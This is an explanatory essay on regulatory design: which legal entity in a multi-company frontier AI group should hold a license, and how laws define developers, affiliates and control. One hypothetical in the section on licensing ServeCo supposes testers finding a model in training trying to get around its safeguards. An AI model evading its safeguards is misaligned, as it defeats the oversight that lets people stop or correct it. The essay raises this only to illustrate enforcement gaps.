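# Which company in an AI group should hold the license

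## Why the name on an AI license matters

A frontier AI license would be a government's permission to develop or release the most capable AI models. It would come with conditions, and a developer that broke them could be fined or lose the license. As of December 2026, the United States has no such license. Several bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, and one of them would create a licensing system.

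If a licensing law passes, each license will have to name a holder. That is simple for a business that consists of one company, but frontier AI developers often divide their work among several companies under a parent, and some depend heavily on outside investors and cloud providers. The choice of holder then affects whom the regulator can order to stop, and whose money it can reach if they disobey.

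### Parents, subsidiaries and limited liability

A legal entity is a person or organization that can legally own property, sign contracts, hold a license and be sued. A corporation is a legal entity, and so is each corporation it owns. A parent is a company that controls another company, its subsidiary, through ownership. A corporate group is a set of legal entities under common control, though each law sets its own test for control.

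The companies in a group are legally separate, even if they share a logo and a chief executive. Each has its own assets and debts, and a court judgment against one is not a judgment against the others. Shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose what they put into a company but do not normally have to pay its debts. This protects a parent that owns every share in a subsidiary just as it protects someone who owns ten shares in an airline. So a parent is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts or breaches of the law.

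A parent company still has to honor any guarantee it gave for a subsidiary's debt, and it is still liable for unlawful acts by its own staff. Courts also occasionally disregard the legal separation between owner and company (known as piercing the corporate veil), typically where the owner abused that separation or used the company for fraud. A regulator could not rely on this, because it would have to win in court after the harm had happened. Legislators can bind the parent more dependably by writing duties for it into the licensing law from the start.

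Companies can have legitimate reasons to form a group with many layers. They set up subsidiaries for tax, for borrowing, or to operate abroad, and limited liability lets people fund risky ventures without staking everything they own. But a structure chosen for these reasons can still make a license ineffective.

Take an invented group. Holdco is a holding company, meaning that its main business is owning other companies, and it directly owns four:

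- ResearchCo employs the researchers and runs training.
- ComputeCo holds the contracts for cloud computing.
- ModelCo owns the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model.
- ServeCo sells access to customers.

None of the four subsidiaries owns any part of another. ResearchCo's creditors ordinarily have no claim on ModelCo's weights, ServeCo's revenue or Holdco.

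### What a license would permit

An AI license could take several forms. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could issue one license before work begins, with conditions that apply through deployment. It could also issue a separate license for each stage, or require a license only for deployment and refuse it to a model whose training was unsafe or insecure.

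Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, illustrates the staged version with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers. OpenAI would apply for another to train a model in them, then apply again before offering the finished model to customers. Smith proposes that developers be required to train in secure facilities, restrict access to the weights and guard against insider threats. They would also have to test a model for dangerous capabilities at intervals during training and again before release, then monitor how it behaves in use.

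At Holdco, the design of the licensing system affects which companies would hold a license. A single license would require choosing one of the five. Staged licenses would probably go to the outside cloud provider, ResearchCo and ServeCo, leaving ModelCo without one even though it owns the weights that Smith wants license conditions to protect from theft. A license for deployment alone would most naturally go to ServeCo, which would then have to vouch for training that another company carried out. Smith argues against regulating deployment alone because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before anyone applied to release it. He also warns that an excessively complex regime could entrench a handful of powerful companies, which is a reason not to require a license from every entity.

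Even a license for a single AI model would need a license holder, an entity with first responsibility for meeting its conditions. The model cannot fill that role because it is not a legal entity and cannot sign an application, pay a penalty or appear in court. Aviation has a comparable arrangement in the type certificate, which approves an aircraft design but is held by a named company that has to report defects to the regulator.

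### What goes wrong with the wrong name

Suppose the regulator issues the license to ResearchCo because it does the training. Holdco sends ResearchCo just enough each month to cover salaries, so ResearchCo never has more than $5 million in the bank. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, gives a realistic scale of penalties. Breaking an emergency order to suspend a model would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

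If ResearchCo ignored such an order for ten days, a single violation could bring a penalty of $100 million. ResearchCo has about $5 million, half of the first day's penalty, and the government could not collect the rest from Holdco unless the law says otherwise. The government could drive ResearchCo into bankruptcy, but Holdco could then form a new subsidiary and hire the same researchers. A fine that looked large enough to deter a rich group would cost it only about $5 million, though it would also have to replace the subsidiary. Bankruptcy would also remove the company that is supposed to monitor the model and report incidents.

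Now suppose the license goes to ServeCo, which has plenty of cash. During a training run, testers discover that the new model is trying to get around its safeguards, and the regulator orders the license holder to stop the run. ServeCo's staff handle sales and customer accounts, and none of them can log in to the training cluster. ServeCo cannot replace ResearchCo's managers because it owns no shares in ResearchCo, and it cannot cancel the cloud contracts because they belong to ComputeCo. It can only ask its sister companies to stop the run. If they refuse, it can truthfully tell the regulator that it did everything in its power.

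The regulator could still revoke ServeCo's license. Losing all sales would hurt Holdco, perhaps enough that its directors would halt the run themselves. But this pressure is indirect and works only while the group cares more about current sales than about the model in training, so it works poorly on a model the group means to use internally. ModelCo would also still own the weights and could offer them to another distributor.

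The name on the license also affects which company's records a regulator can inspect. A regulator with the right to examine ServeCo's records would find invoices and usage logs, but the training logs would be at ResearchCo.

Holdco seems a strong candidate because it has the money and can dismiss the directors of all four subsidiaries. But it employs no researchers and runs no training, so its directors might learn of a problem only when ResearchCo told them. A law can also bind Holdco without making it the license holder. The better arrangement depends on facts about the group that the regulator has to establish first.

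### Licensing in December 2026

Licensing fell out of favor and has come back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The federal government later turned against regulation, and lawmakers elsewhere settled on a lighter approach, in which developers publish safety frameworks describing how they will assess and limit severe risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the latest turn to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability in cyber operations. Trump administration officials, who had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months, then markedly changed their statements and actions.

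California, New York and Illinois have moved ahead of Congress by enacting frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recounts. These laws require developers to disclose and report, but not to wait for permission. The institute defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The laws still have to assign these duties to someone, and they assign them to a "frontier developer", broadly the entity that trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. They also use a revenue test to identify the large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

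The federal executive already has something close to a system of approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring such approval would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Because this approach is not yet formalized, it presumably depends a good deal on the companies' cooperation, and the government has no federal license to revoke if one stops cooperating.

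The developers' promises to let outsiders see their work are weaker still. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that these commitments "are ultimately only voluntary". The groups were lobbying for binding rules and wrote before the auditor deadline, but they were right that the companies decide how far such promises go. A chief executive can also make a voluntary promise on behalf of a whole brand without saying which subsidiary is making it, whereas an enforceable order has to go to a particular legal entity.

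Three federal bills would supply enforceable orders. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. A day earlier, according to Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which is text for comment. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. They differ in how far the government would go before a release:

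| Bill | Before a model's release | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs the government's approval | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organizations |

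Only MONITOR is a licensing bill in the full sense. The July version of FRONTIER also uses the word "license", but Trahan's office explains that under that bill the government would license verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, treats review by these private bodies as one strong option and direct review by CAISI, the government's evaluator of AI models, as another.

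The SAFE draft, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three, has no general license, but it depends just as much on identifying the right company. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If "developer" meant ResearchCo alone, victims would be suing a company with $5 million. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or how much goes into developing them. At Holdco, a limit on computing power would involve ComputeCo's contracts as well as ResearchCo's training runs. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs before the draft text, adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the draft's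 other measures would wait 18 months.

FRONTIER's July text shows how drafting can leave a gap. It defined a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to, and it let the Commerce Secretary suspend "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use of the model. ResearchCo fits that definition. ServeCo may not, because it deploys the model but has never trained one, and its lawyers could argue that a suspension order does not cover it. Counting affiliates (companies under common control) would help, but the summary includes them only when measuring a developer's size.

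The July version of the bill, which Congressman Jay Obernolte co-led with Trahan, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally on the revised one. A group like Holdco could therefore have one subsidiary on a federal license and another filing reports with a state, unless somebody makes the two match.

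### The order of decisions

A regulator that starts by choosing the license holder will tend to accept whichever company the group proposes. It would do better to order its decisions so that each one settles what the next depends on.

1. Find out who does the licensed work. At Holdco this means learning who can start and stop a training run, who can copy the weights and who can cut off customers, whatever the organization chart suggests.
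2. Decide which companies count as one group, so that Holdco cannot shrink its obligations by moving a piece of the work into another subsidiary.
3. Choose the license holder from among the companies in that group.
4. Bind the companies above and beside it. Holdco might become an approved parent, one that the regulator has vetted and given stated duties without making it the license holder. Elsewhere the entity at the top may be a nonprofit, as at OpenAI, and a cloud provider outside the group may control something the license depends on.
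5. Keep the license in the right place when the group changes, for instance when Holdco sells ModelCo or moves the researchers to a new employer.

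## Finding the company that does the licensed work

A group that applies for a license will supply its own account of which company does what. The regulator should check that account against records that staff created for other purposes, such as payroll, cloud invoices and login histories. A year of login records is much harder to alter than an organization chart, which executives can redraw in an afternoon to suit a regulator.

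### Drawing the chart and filling in the inventory

The regulator first needs a chart of the group that lists each company's full legal name, its owners and their percentage stakes, and its directors and officers. The chart should also mark anyone who holds jobs in two of the companies at once, because courts have special rules for deciding which company such a person was acting for.

New York will soon collect some of this information. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. For a publicly traded company, the cutoff is 50%. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes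 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act uses "large frontier developer" and "such owner" as if they always meant the same company, but at Holdco, ResearchCo trains the model and ModelCo owns it.

Ownership shows who could give orders, but not who does the work. To find that out, the regulator should pick one model, preferably the largest the group is training or planning, and ask six questions about it. A group may use different companies for different models, so answers about "our models" in general can mislead.

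The Holdco group needs a fuller description at this point. Holdco itself has a board, a chief executive and a small staff of accountants and lawyers. Its chief executive is also the president of ResearchCo. ModelCo has two directors and no engineers. The inventory for the group's newest model looks like this:

| Question | Answer at Holdco | Documents that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a training run? | The chief executive, within a budget from Holdco's board | Board minutes, written delegations of authority, the plan allocating computing power |
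| Who employs the staff? | ResearchCo | Employment contracts, payroll and tax records |
| Who contracts for computing power? | ComputeCo, using Holdco's money | Cloud contracts, invoices, bank transfers |
| Who holds the weights? | ModelCo owns them, ResearchCo's engineers control the storage, and ServeCo runs a copy for customers | Intellectual property agreements, encryption key records, access logs |
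| Who decides on release? | A committee of executives from Holdco, ResearchCo and ServeCo, which the chief executive can overrule | Committee minutes, release approvals, the published safety framework |
| Who can stop a run? | ResearchCo's on-call engineers, within minutes, or ComputeCo, by suspending the cloud account | System permissions, suspension terms in the cloud contract, the record of a drill |

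The row on weights lists three companies, and the regulator should keep all three. ModelCo owns the weights, which determines who can sell the model. But a thief would target the weights in ResearchCo's storage or the copy ServeCo runs, so a security condition that bound only ModelCo would protect very little.

To find which company makes the release decision, a regulator can start with the safety framework. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from an online archive of AI laws, requires large frontier developers to publish one. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, how it secures unreleased weights, and what internal governance puts the framework into practice. A developer may black out trade secrets but must keep the full version for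 five years, and a licensing regulator should ask for that version. The regulator can then check the committee's minutes to see whether decisions were made the way the framework describes.

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Someone filling in a form might well write "Holdco" because its board can replace ResearchCo's directors, but that could take days, and a run can do a lot in that time. The regulator can settle the matter by asking the group to halt a small run while an inspector watches and notes which company's employee halts it.

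Records will sometimes conflict. Suppose ModelCo's minutes show its two directors approving all of that year's training runs at one meeting in December, while the system logs show that the runs began in March. The minutes may be good evidence of who had authority on paper, but the logs are better evidence of who exercised it. However, several people may share an account, and an account in ResearchCo's name may belong to a contractor or to someone on Holdco's payroll, so the regulator should match account names to employment records.

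Somebody also has to repeat the inventory. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks. The same auditor could check the inventory at little extra cost, since much of the evidence is the same.

### What "trained, or initiated the training of" covers

The regulator can then compare the facts in the inventory with the wording of the law. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, meaning one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. FRONTIER's July text uses the same phrase but applies it to an "entity" rather than a "person".

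ResearchCo fits the word "trained", because its employees prepare the data and run the job. "Initiated" is less clear. A ResearchCo engineer launched the run, which suggests that ResearchCo initiated it. But the chief executive approved the run first, and in ordinary speech a client can initiate a building project without doing any of the construction. On that reading, Holdco may be a frontier developer too. The drafters probably included "initiated" just to cover a company that is partway through a run and has not yet "trained" a model.

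Both verbs are in the past tense, so a company planning its first large run is not a frontier developer until the run starts. That does little harm in a law about publishing and reporting, but it would be a serious flaw in a law that required a license before training, because the duty to apply would arise only after training had begun. A licensing law would need to cover anyone who "trains or intends to train" a frontier model.

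SB 53 uses the word "intends" only for computing power. It requires that the person who trained the model also "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. At Holdco, ResearchCo's engineers run their jobs on machines that ComputeCo rents. Most people would say that ResearchCo uses the machines, and a court would probably agree. Still, the group could argue otherwise, and the FRONTIER text leaves this condition out.

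"Person" causes more trouble, because SB 53 never defines it in the codified definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, or anywhere else. A corporation almost certainly counts as a person, as it does in most statutes, but it is unclear whether five companies working together can count as one. SB 53 could have used broader wording. PocketLaw's *Section 82047* reproduces a definition from a 1974 California ballot initiative that extends "person" to any "group of persons acting in concert". New York's RAISE Act, which otherwise follows SB 53 closely, uses almost the same phrase.

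ResearchCo's lawyers could argue that California's legislators left the phrase out on purpose. The state could answer that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes. FRONTIER's definitions section does not define "entity" either, and a loose group of companies is even harder to describe as an entity than as a person.

California may clarify some of this soon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how SB 53 works for years. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

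Those aims can conflict with accuracy. Anyone can look up which company in the Holdco group owns a trademark or appears in the customer terms, but Holdco can change both by signing a few documents. Access logs are much better evidence of who trains the model, but outsiders can't read them without the group's cooperation or a legal order.

### The European test: who puts the model on the market

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that has another firm build a model for it and then markets the model itself is the provider. If a consortium has several organizations develop a model and then places it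 on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission expects to judge these cases one by one.

At Holdco the answer depends on contracts between the sister companies:

- If ServeCo ordered the model from ResearchCo and sells it under its own name, ServeCo is the provider, although it has never trained anything.
- If ResearchCo developed the model for itself and then supplied it to ServeCo in the EU, ResearchCo is the provider of the model. ServeCo may separately be the provider of the chatbot it builds on top.
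- If Holdco ordered the model and markets it under Holdco's trademark through ServeCo, Holdco is probably the provider.

Sister companies often work together without a written contract. In that case, the closest example is probably the consortium, with Holdco as coordinator, but the Commission might not accept the analogy. A regulator using the European test should therefore add any development agreement between the companies, the trademark registration and the customer terms to the inventory.

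Because the European and American definitions differ, a group could have one company responsible for a model in Europe and another responsible for the same model in the United States. Suppose ModelCo pays ResearchCo to train a model, then markets it in Europe under its own name. In Europe, ModelCo is the provider because it had the model developed. In California, ResearchCo is the frontier developer because it did the training, and ModelCo is not one unless a court reads "initiated" broadly.

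Including the company that ordered the model closes a loophole, but that company may know little about the training. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing from the law firm Slaughter and May, describes a similar problem with businesses that take on a provider's role after rebranding or changing a high-risk AI system. Many of a provider's duties depend on knowledge of the system, or control over it, that such a business may not have. The EU's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, and the firm considers many of the issues most important to providers still unclear.

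A test based on whether a model is placed on the market is also an awkward fit for a license to train. The Commission partly deals with this by treating internal use as placing a model on the market when the use is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. If Holdco kept a model purely to speed up its own research, the model might have no provider.

Other parts of the guidelines are more useful to a licensing regulator. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission expects it to estimate the total before the main training run begins. That estimate is good evidence of who planned the run. The Commission also treats later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as work on the same model. So Holdco could not create a legally new model just by having another subsidiary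 do the fine-tuning for the provider. (Outside firms that modify someone else's model fall under separate rules.)

### Bestfoods: who runs the dangerous activity

The tests so far come from statutes, whose wording a group can study before it allocates the work. American courts have also decided when a parent is itself doing work that, on paper, belongs to its subsidiary. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods*, a unanimous 1998 Supreme Court decision.

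In 1965 a company called CPC set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy a chemical business with a plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The subsidiary kept polluting the site, as the previous owner had. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. State officials then found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste. By the time the federal government sued over the cleanup, which would cost tens of millions of dollars, the subsidiary no longer existed. The government wanted CPC to pay under a pollution statute that makes anyone who "operated" a facility liable.

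The trial court held CPC liable, largely because it owned the whole subsidiary and had put its own people in management. The appeals court disagreed, saying a parent is directly liable only if it runs the plant in the subsidiary's place or alongside it as a kind of joint venturer. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. It held that a parent becomes an operator by operating the plant itself, and that controlling the subsidiary, however actively, is not enough. Operating meant managing, directing or conducting work specifically related to pollution, including decisions about complying with environmental rules.

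Much then depends on whom a person was working for at the time. Executives often hold posts in both parent and subsidiary, and courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The government can try to show that such a person was acting for the parent instead. This is easier to show when the person works only for the parent. CPC had such an official, who played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's toxic risks. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether this made CPC an operator.

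A later appeals court ruling about a polluted mine shows that having the power to stop an activity, and even using it, does not make someone its operator. The US government had once ordered the mine to shut down, but the court did not hold it liable because it had never managed anything related to the pollution. The court did hold a company called Sterling liable, because the man directing the response to a cleanup order was acting for Sterling.

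In Holdco's case, the training run takes the place of the plant. The relevant work is whatever bears on the danger: choosing safeguards, testing for dangerous capabilities, securing the weights and deciding whether to continue after a warning. ResearchCo does all of this, so it is the operator. Holdco owns the shares and sets the budget, as parent companies ordinarily do. Holdco's chief executive approves each run but is also ResearchCo's president, so a court would start by presuming that the executive gives that approval on ResearchCo's behalf.

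One new employee could change the result. If Holdco hired a safety director who had no position at ResearchCo but told ResearchCo's engineers which tests they could skip, Holdco would be taking part in the dangerous work through its own agent. It would then probably count as an operator alongside ResearchCo. The six-question inventory could easily miss the evidence, which would be in emails and chat messages.

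In AI licensing, this test would give a parent company an incentive to stay out of safety decisions, because getting involved increases its risk of liability. A regulator would usually want the parent involved. The Court in Bestfoods was also interpreting a single word in a pollution statute, so courts would not automatically apply the test to an AI law. Legislators who want the test should write it into the law, for instance by defining "developer" to include anyone who directs a training run.

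### Intermountain Microwave: who really controls the license

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations in the United States, has dealt with a problem closer to this one, in which the license names one company but someone else may be running the station. Federal law forbids a licensee to transfer control without the FCC's consent, so the FCC has to determine who actually has control. It set out six factors for doing so in a 1963 decision called *Intermountain Microwave*. It replaced them for spectrum leasing in 2003 but has continued to use them for other arrangements.

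Suppose ResearchCo held a training license. The factors, adapted from a radio station to a training run, would come out as follows:

| Factor | Answer at Holdco |
|---|---|
| Does the licensee have unrestricted use of the equipment? | No, because ComputeCo can suspend the cloud account |
| Who controls daily operations? | ResearchCo |
| Who makes policy decisions, including applications to the regulator? | Holdco's chief executive and lawyers |
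| Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff? | ResearchCo |
| Who pays the bills? | Holdco, through monthly transfers to ResearchCo and ComputeCo |
| Who receives the profits? | ServeCo collects the revenue, and the profits go to Holdco |

The FCC weighs the factors together, and no single one is decisive. ResearchCo does the daily work and has the staff, while Holdco sets policy, handles the money and receives the profit. On balance, Holdco appears to be in control, the opposite of the result under Bestfoods.

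A court applying Bestfoods looks at who carries out the activity, while the FCC looks at who controls the business that carries it out. Holdco's payments hardly matter under Bestfoods but count heavily with the FCC. The chief executive's two jobs help Holdco under Bestfoods because of the presumption about joint officers, but the FCC would see them as another sign that ResearchCo does not set its own policy.

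Control by Holdco would not make ResearchCo's license improper. Parent companies often control licensed subsidiaries openly, and the FCC's concern is with controllers it has not approved. Holdco therefore has to appear in the application so that the regulator can examine it too. If ServeCo applied for the training license instead, it would fail every factor except collecting revenue, and the regulator should refuse the application.

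### When no company meets the definition

A group can also divide the work among its companies so that each can deny being the developer. SB 53's wording makes this possible. Suppose Holdco creates a fifth subsidiary, TuneCo. ResearchCo trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and TuneCo then uses another 6 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The law counts both stages, so the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the finished model is a frontier model.

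But a frontier developer has to be a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. ResearchCo used 7 × 10²⁵ and TuneCo used 6 × 10²⁵, so each can say that it fell short. California could not add the two companies' totals together, because SB 53 counts affiliates only when measuring a developer's revenue. However, when a developer modifies an earlier model, SB 53 adds the original training run to the count, which arguably brings TuneCo's figure to the full 1.3 × 10²⁶. The state might well win on that argument, but while the case went on, the group would be using a frontier model for which no company accepted the duty to publish a transparency report or to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

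Under the American wording, dividing the work by function is less likely to leave nobody responsible. Holdco can say that it only approved the run, ComputeCo that it only rented machines, and ModelCo that it only received the weights, but ResearchCo still trained the model. The usual danger is that the one company that clearly fits the wording has only $5 million in the bank.

Each condition that a single company has to meet makes it more likely that no company in the group fits the definition. SB 53 has two such conditions, training the model and using the computing power. The European definition has more, since the company must develop the model or have it developed, place it on the market, and do so under its own name. A group can have a different subsidiary meet each condition. A definition is much harder to escape if it joins its conditions with "or", for example by covering any company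 that trains a frontier model, has one trained for it, or directs the training.

Another remedy is New York's "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably cover ResearchCo and TuneCo together. The state would have to prove that they acted in concert, which should not be hard when both companies have the same owner and work on the same model. But a group of persons cannot sign a license. The RAISE Act also lets a large developer argue that another person is responsible for the harm, so the companies could keep blaming each other after the state had grouped them.

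According to Slaughter and May, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems provide for assessing "split architectures" as a whole, so that developers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. A licensing law could treat a divided company the same way, by adding up what all its subsidiaries do before deciding whether the group needs a license.

The law would still need a default for cases in which the inventory is incomplete or the companies contradict each other. It could presume that the top company in the group is the developer until the group proves otherwise. The Commission already puts a similar burden on providers whose models pass the computing threshold. A provider that wants to show that its model poses no systemic risk has to supply the evidence. This default would give Holdco a good reason to hand over an accurate inventory, since a vague one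 would leave Holdco responsible.

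## Deciding which companies count as one group

A law that adds up the activities of a group's companies needs a rule for deciding which companies belong to the group. Almost any rule would work for Holdco, because it owns every share in its four subsidiaries. Many real groups are harder to define. A developer might own 40% of a data center business, share a chief executive with a research firm in which it owns nothing, or depend on cash from one investor with three seats on its board.

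In a licensing law, the rule for grouping companies determines whose money counts when the regulator measures a developer's size, and which companies around the license holder the regulator can examine. Most laws handle both with the word "affiliate", whose meaning depends on how the law defines "control".

### A fixed line at 50%

The simplest test is a percentage of ownership, as in US export controls. The Commerce Department lists foreign companies that others may not supply with certain American goods without a license. In September 2025 it extended those restrictions to any company in which listed companies own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It adds the listed owners' stakes together, so a company is also restricted if two listed companies each own 25% of it.

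An exporter with an accurate list of shareholders can apply this affiliates rule without judging who influences whom. But a listed company can reduce its stake in a subsidiary to 49% and still choose the directors. The department told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. They must then investigate further, but the stake does not by itself block a sale.

The rule also extends a listing only to the companies that the listed company owns, not to its parent or sister companies. A licensing law that copied this approach and started from ResearchCo would cover no other company, because ResearchCo owns none.

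The department suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, through November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China. The rule is now back in force unless the department has extended the suspension.

### The bank test

American banking law starts at a lower percentage and leaves room for judgment. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 regulates companies that control banks. Under the act, a company controls another if it meets any one of three conditions:

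- It owns or can vote 25% or more of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the other company's directors.
- The Federal Reserve finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it has a controlling influence over the other company's management or policies.

Anyone can check the first condition against a share register. The second covers an investor that holds few shares but has a contract letting it appoint most of the board. The third covers arrangements that nobody foresaw. For decades, investors found it hard to predict how the Fed would apply this third condition, because it worked out its views case by case, often in discussions with investors' lawyers that other investors never saw.

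In 2020 the Fed published a set of presumptions that made its approach much easier to follow. As an investor's stake grows, the Fed tolerates fewer other ties. The main presumptions on directors and business dealings are these:

| Investor's share of a voting class | Board seats that create a presumption of control | Business dealings that create a presumption of control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | A quarter or more | 10% or more of the company's yearly revenue or expenses |
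| 10% to under 15% | A quarter or more | 5% or more, or any dealings that are not on market terms |
| 15% to under 25% | A quarter or more, or the chair | 2% or more, or any dealings that are not on market terms |
| 25% or more | None needed, because the act treats the investor as in control | None needed |

The Fed also considers shared managers. An investor with between 5% and 15% of a company's shares can place one of its people in the company's senior management without creating a presumption of control, as long as that person is not the chief executive. At 15% or more, placing anyone there creates the presumption. So does a contract that lets the investor run the company's business, however few shares the investor holds. The investor can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and the Fed can find control where none of them applies.

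Suppose Holdco sells 76% of ComputeCo to pension funds, keeps 24%, and gives up its board seats. ComputeCo still rents computing power from cloud providers and passes it to ResearchCo, its only customer. ComputeCo has left the group under a 50% rule or a bare 25% rule, but it is still in the group under the Fed's presumptions. When a stake is between 15% and 25%, dealings worth 2% of ComputeCo's revenue are enough to keep it in the group, and its dealings with ResearchCo make up 100%.

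The presumptions have a gap at low levels of ownership. If Holdco sold more shares and kept only 4%, the presumption based on dealings would no longer apply, and the act itself presumes that an investor with less than 5% is not in control. Yet ComputeCo would be as dependent on ResearchCo as before. The FCC's six factors for radio licenses would handle this case better because they don't require the controller to own any shares, but they are much less predictable.

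### When a low line joins too many companies

A 25% line can also count too many companies as controllers. Up to four investors can each hold 25% of the same class of shares, and the bank test treats all four as controllers. This does little harm when the test is used to decide whose background to check, but it causes trouble when a law adds up the sizes of the companies in a group.

Suppose an investment fund owns 26% of Holdco and 26% of a rival lab. On the bank test the fund controls both, so the two labs are under common control and are each other's affiliates. If each spends $6 billion, each is now part of a $12 billion group, although they compete for the same researchers and would never share a training log. The fund's stakes in chipmakers and retailers might bring in more revenue still. (Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI raises a similar question about whose revenue to count.)

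A licensing law could avoid this by using two tests. For vetting owners, the 25% line and the controlling-influence test seem about right, because including one investor too many only creates some paperwork. For measuring a group's size, the law could count companies under majority ownership, plus any others that share a controller and work on the same model. The shared-controller rule would again include the ComputeCo with a 24% parent, provided "controller" kept the Fed's broader meaning. It would leave out the fund's retailers and the rival lab.

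### "Affiliate" in California and in Congress

SB 53 uses a conventional definition of an affiliate: a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". Holdco directly controls ResearchCo, so it is ResearchCo's affiliate. The other three subsidiaries are also ResearchCo's affiliates because Holdco controls them too.

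The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a shorter definition of an affiliate, which omits the word "directly". It covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", an entity controlled in that way, and an entity under common control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition appears to leave out companies linked only by direct control.

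Taken literally, the definition requires an intermediary, so it excludes direct ownership, the most common relationship in a corporate group. Because Holdco owns ResearchCo directly, it would not count as ResearchCo's affiliate.

It is less clear whether the sister companies, ServeCo and ResearchCo, fit the definition. The government could argue that Holdco is the intermediary that connects them. Holdco's lawyers would reply that an intermediary stands between a controller and the company it controls, whereas Holdco is the controller. The answer might depend on who owns Holdco. If one founder held most of its votes, the founder would control both subsidiaries through Holdco, and they would fit the definition. If thousands of shareholders held small stakes, nobody would control Holdco, and the government's argument would be much weaker.

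The definition would also let a group escape the law by removing layers of companies, whereas drafters usually worry about groups adding them. If Holdco put a shell company between itself and ResearchCo, it would control ResearchCo through an intermediary and immediately become an affiliate.

The drafters probably left out indirect control by accident. Securities law has long used a formula that covers control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and they seem to have shortened it too much. A court might still read the definition to include indirect control, since the literal reading would defeat the purpose of measuring a developer together with its affiliates. But courts are more willing to choose between two meanings of a word than to add missing words, particularly in a law with heavy fines. Congress could fix this by adding "directly or indirectly".

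Neither SB 53 nor the July text defines "control". That hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, but if a developer owns 40% of a data center business, nobody can be sure whether the two count as one group until a court or regulator decides. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model bill for Congress, covers both direct and indirect control. It defines control much as banking law does: 25% of the voting interests, the right to appoint most of the governing body, or a controlling influence of some other kind.

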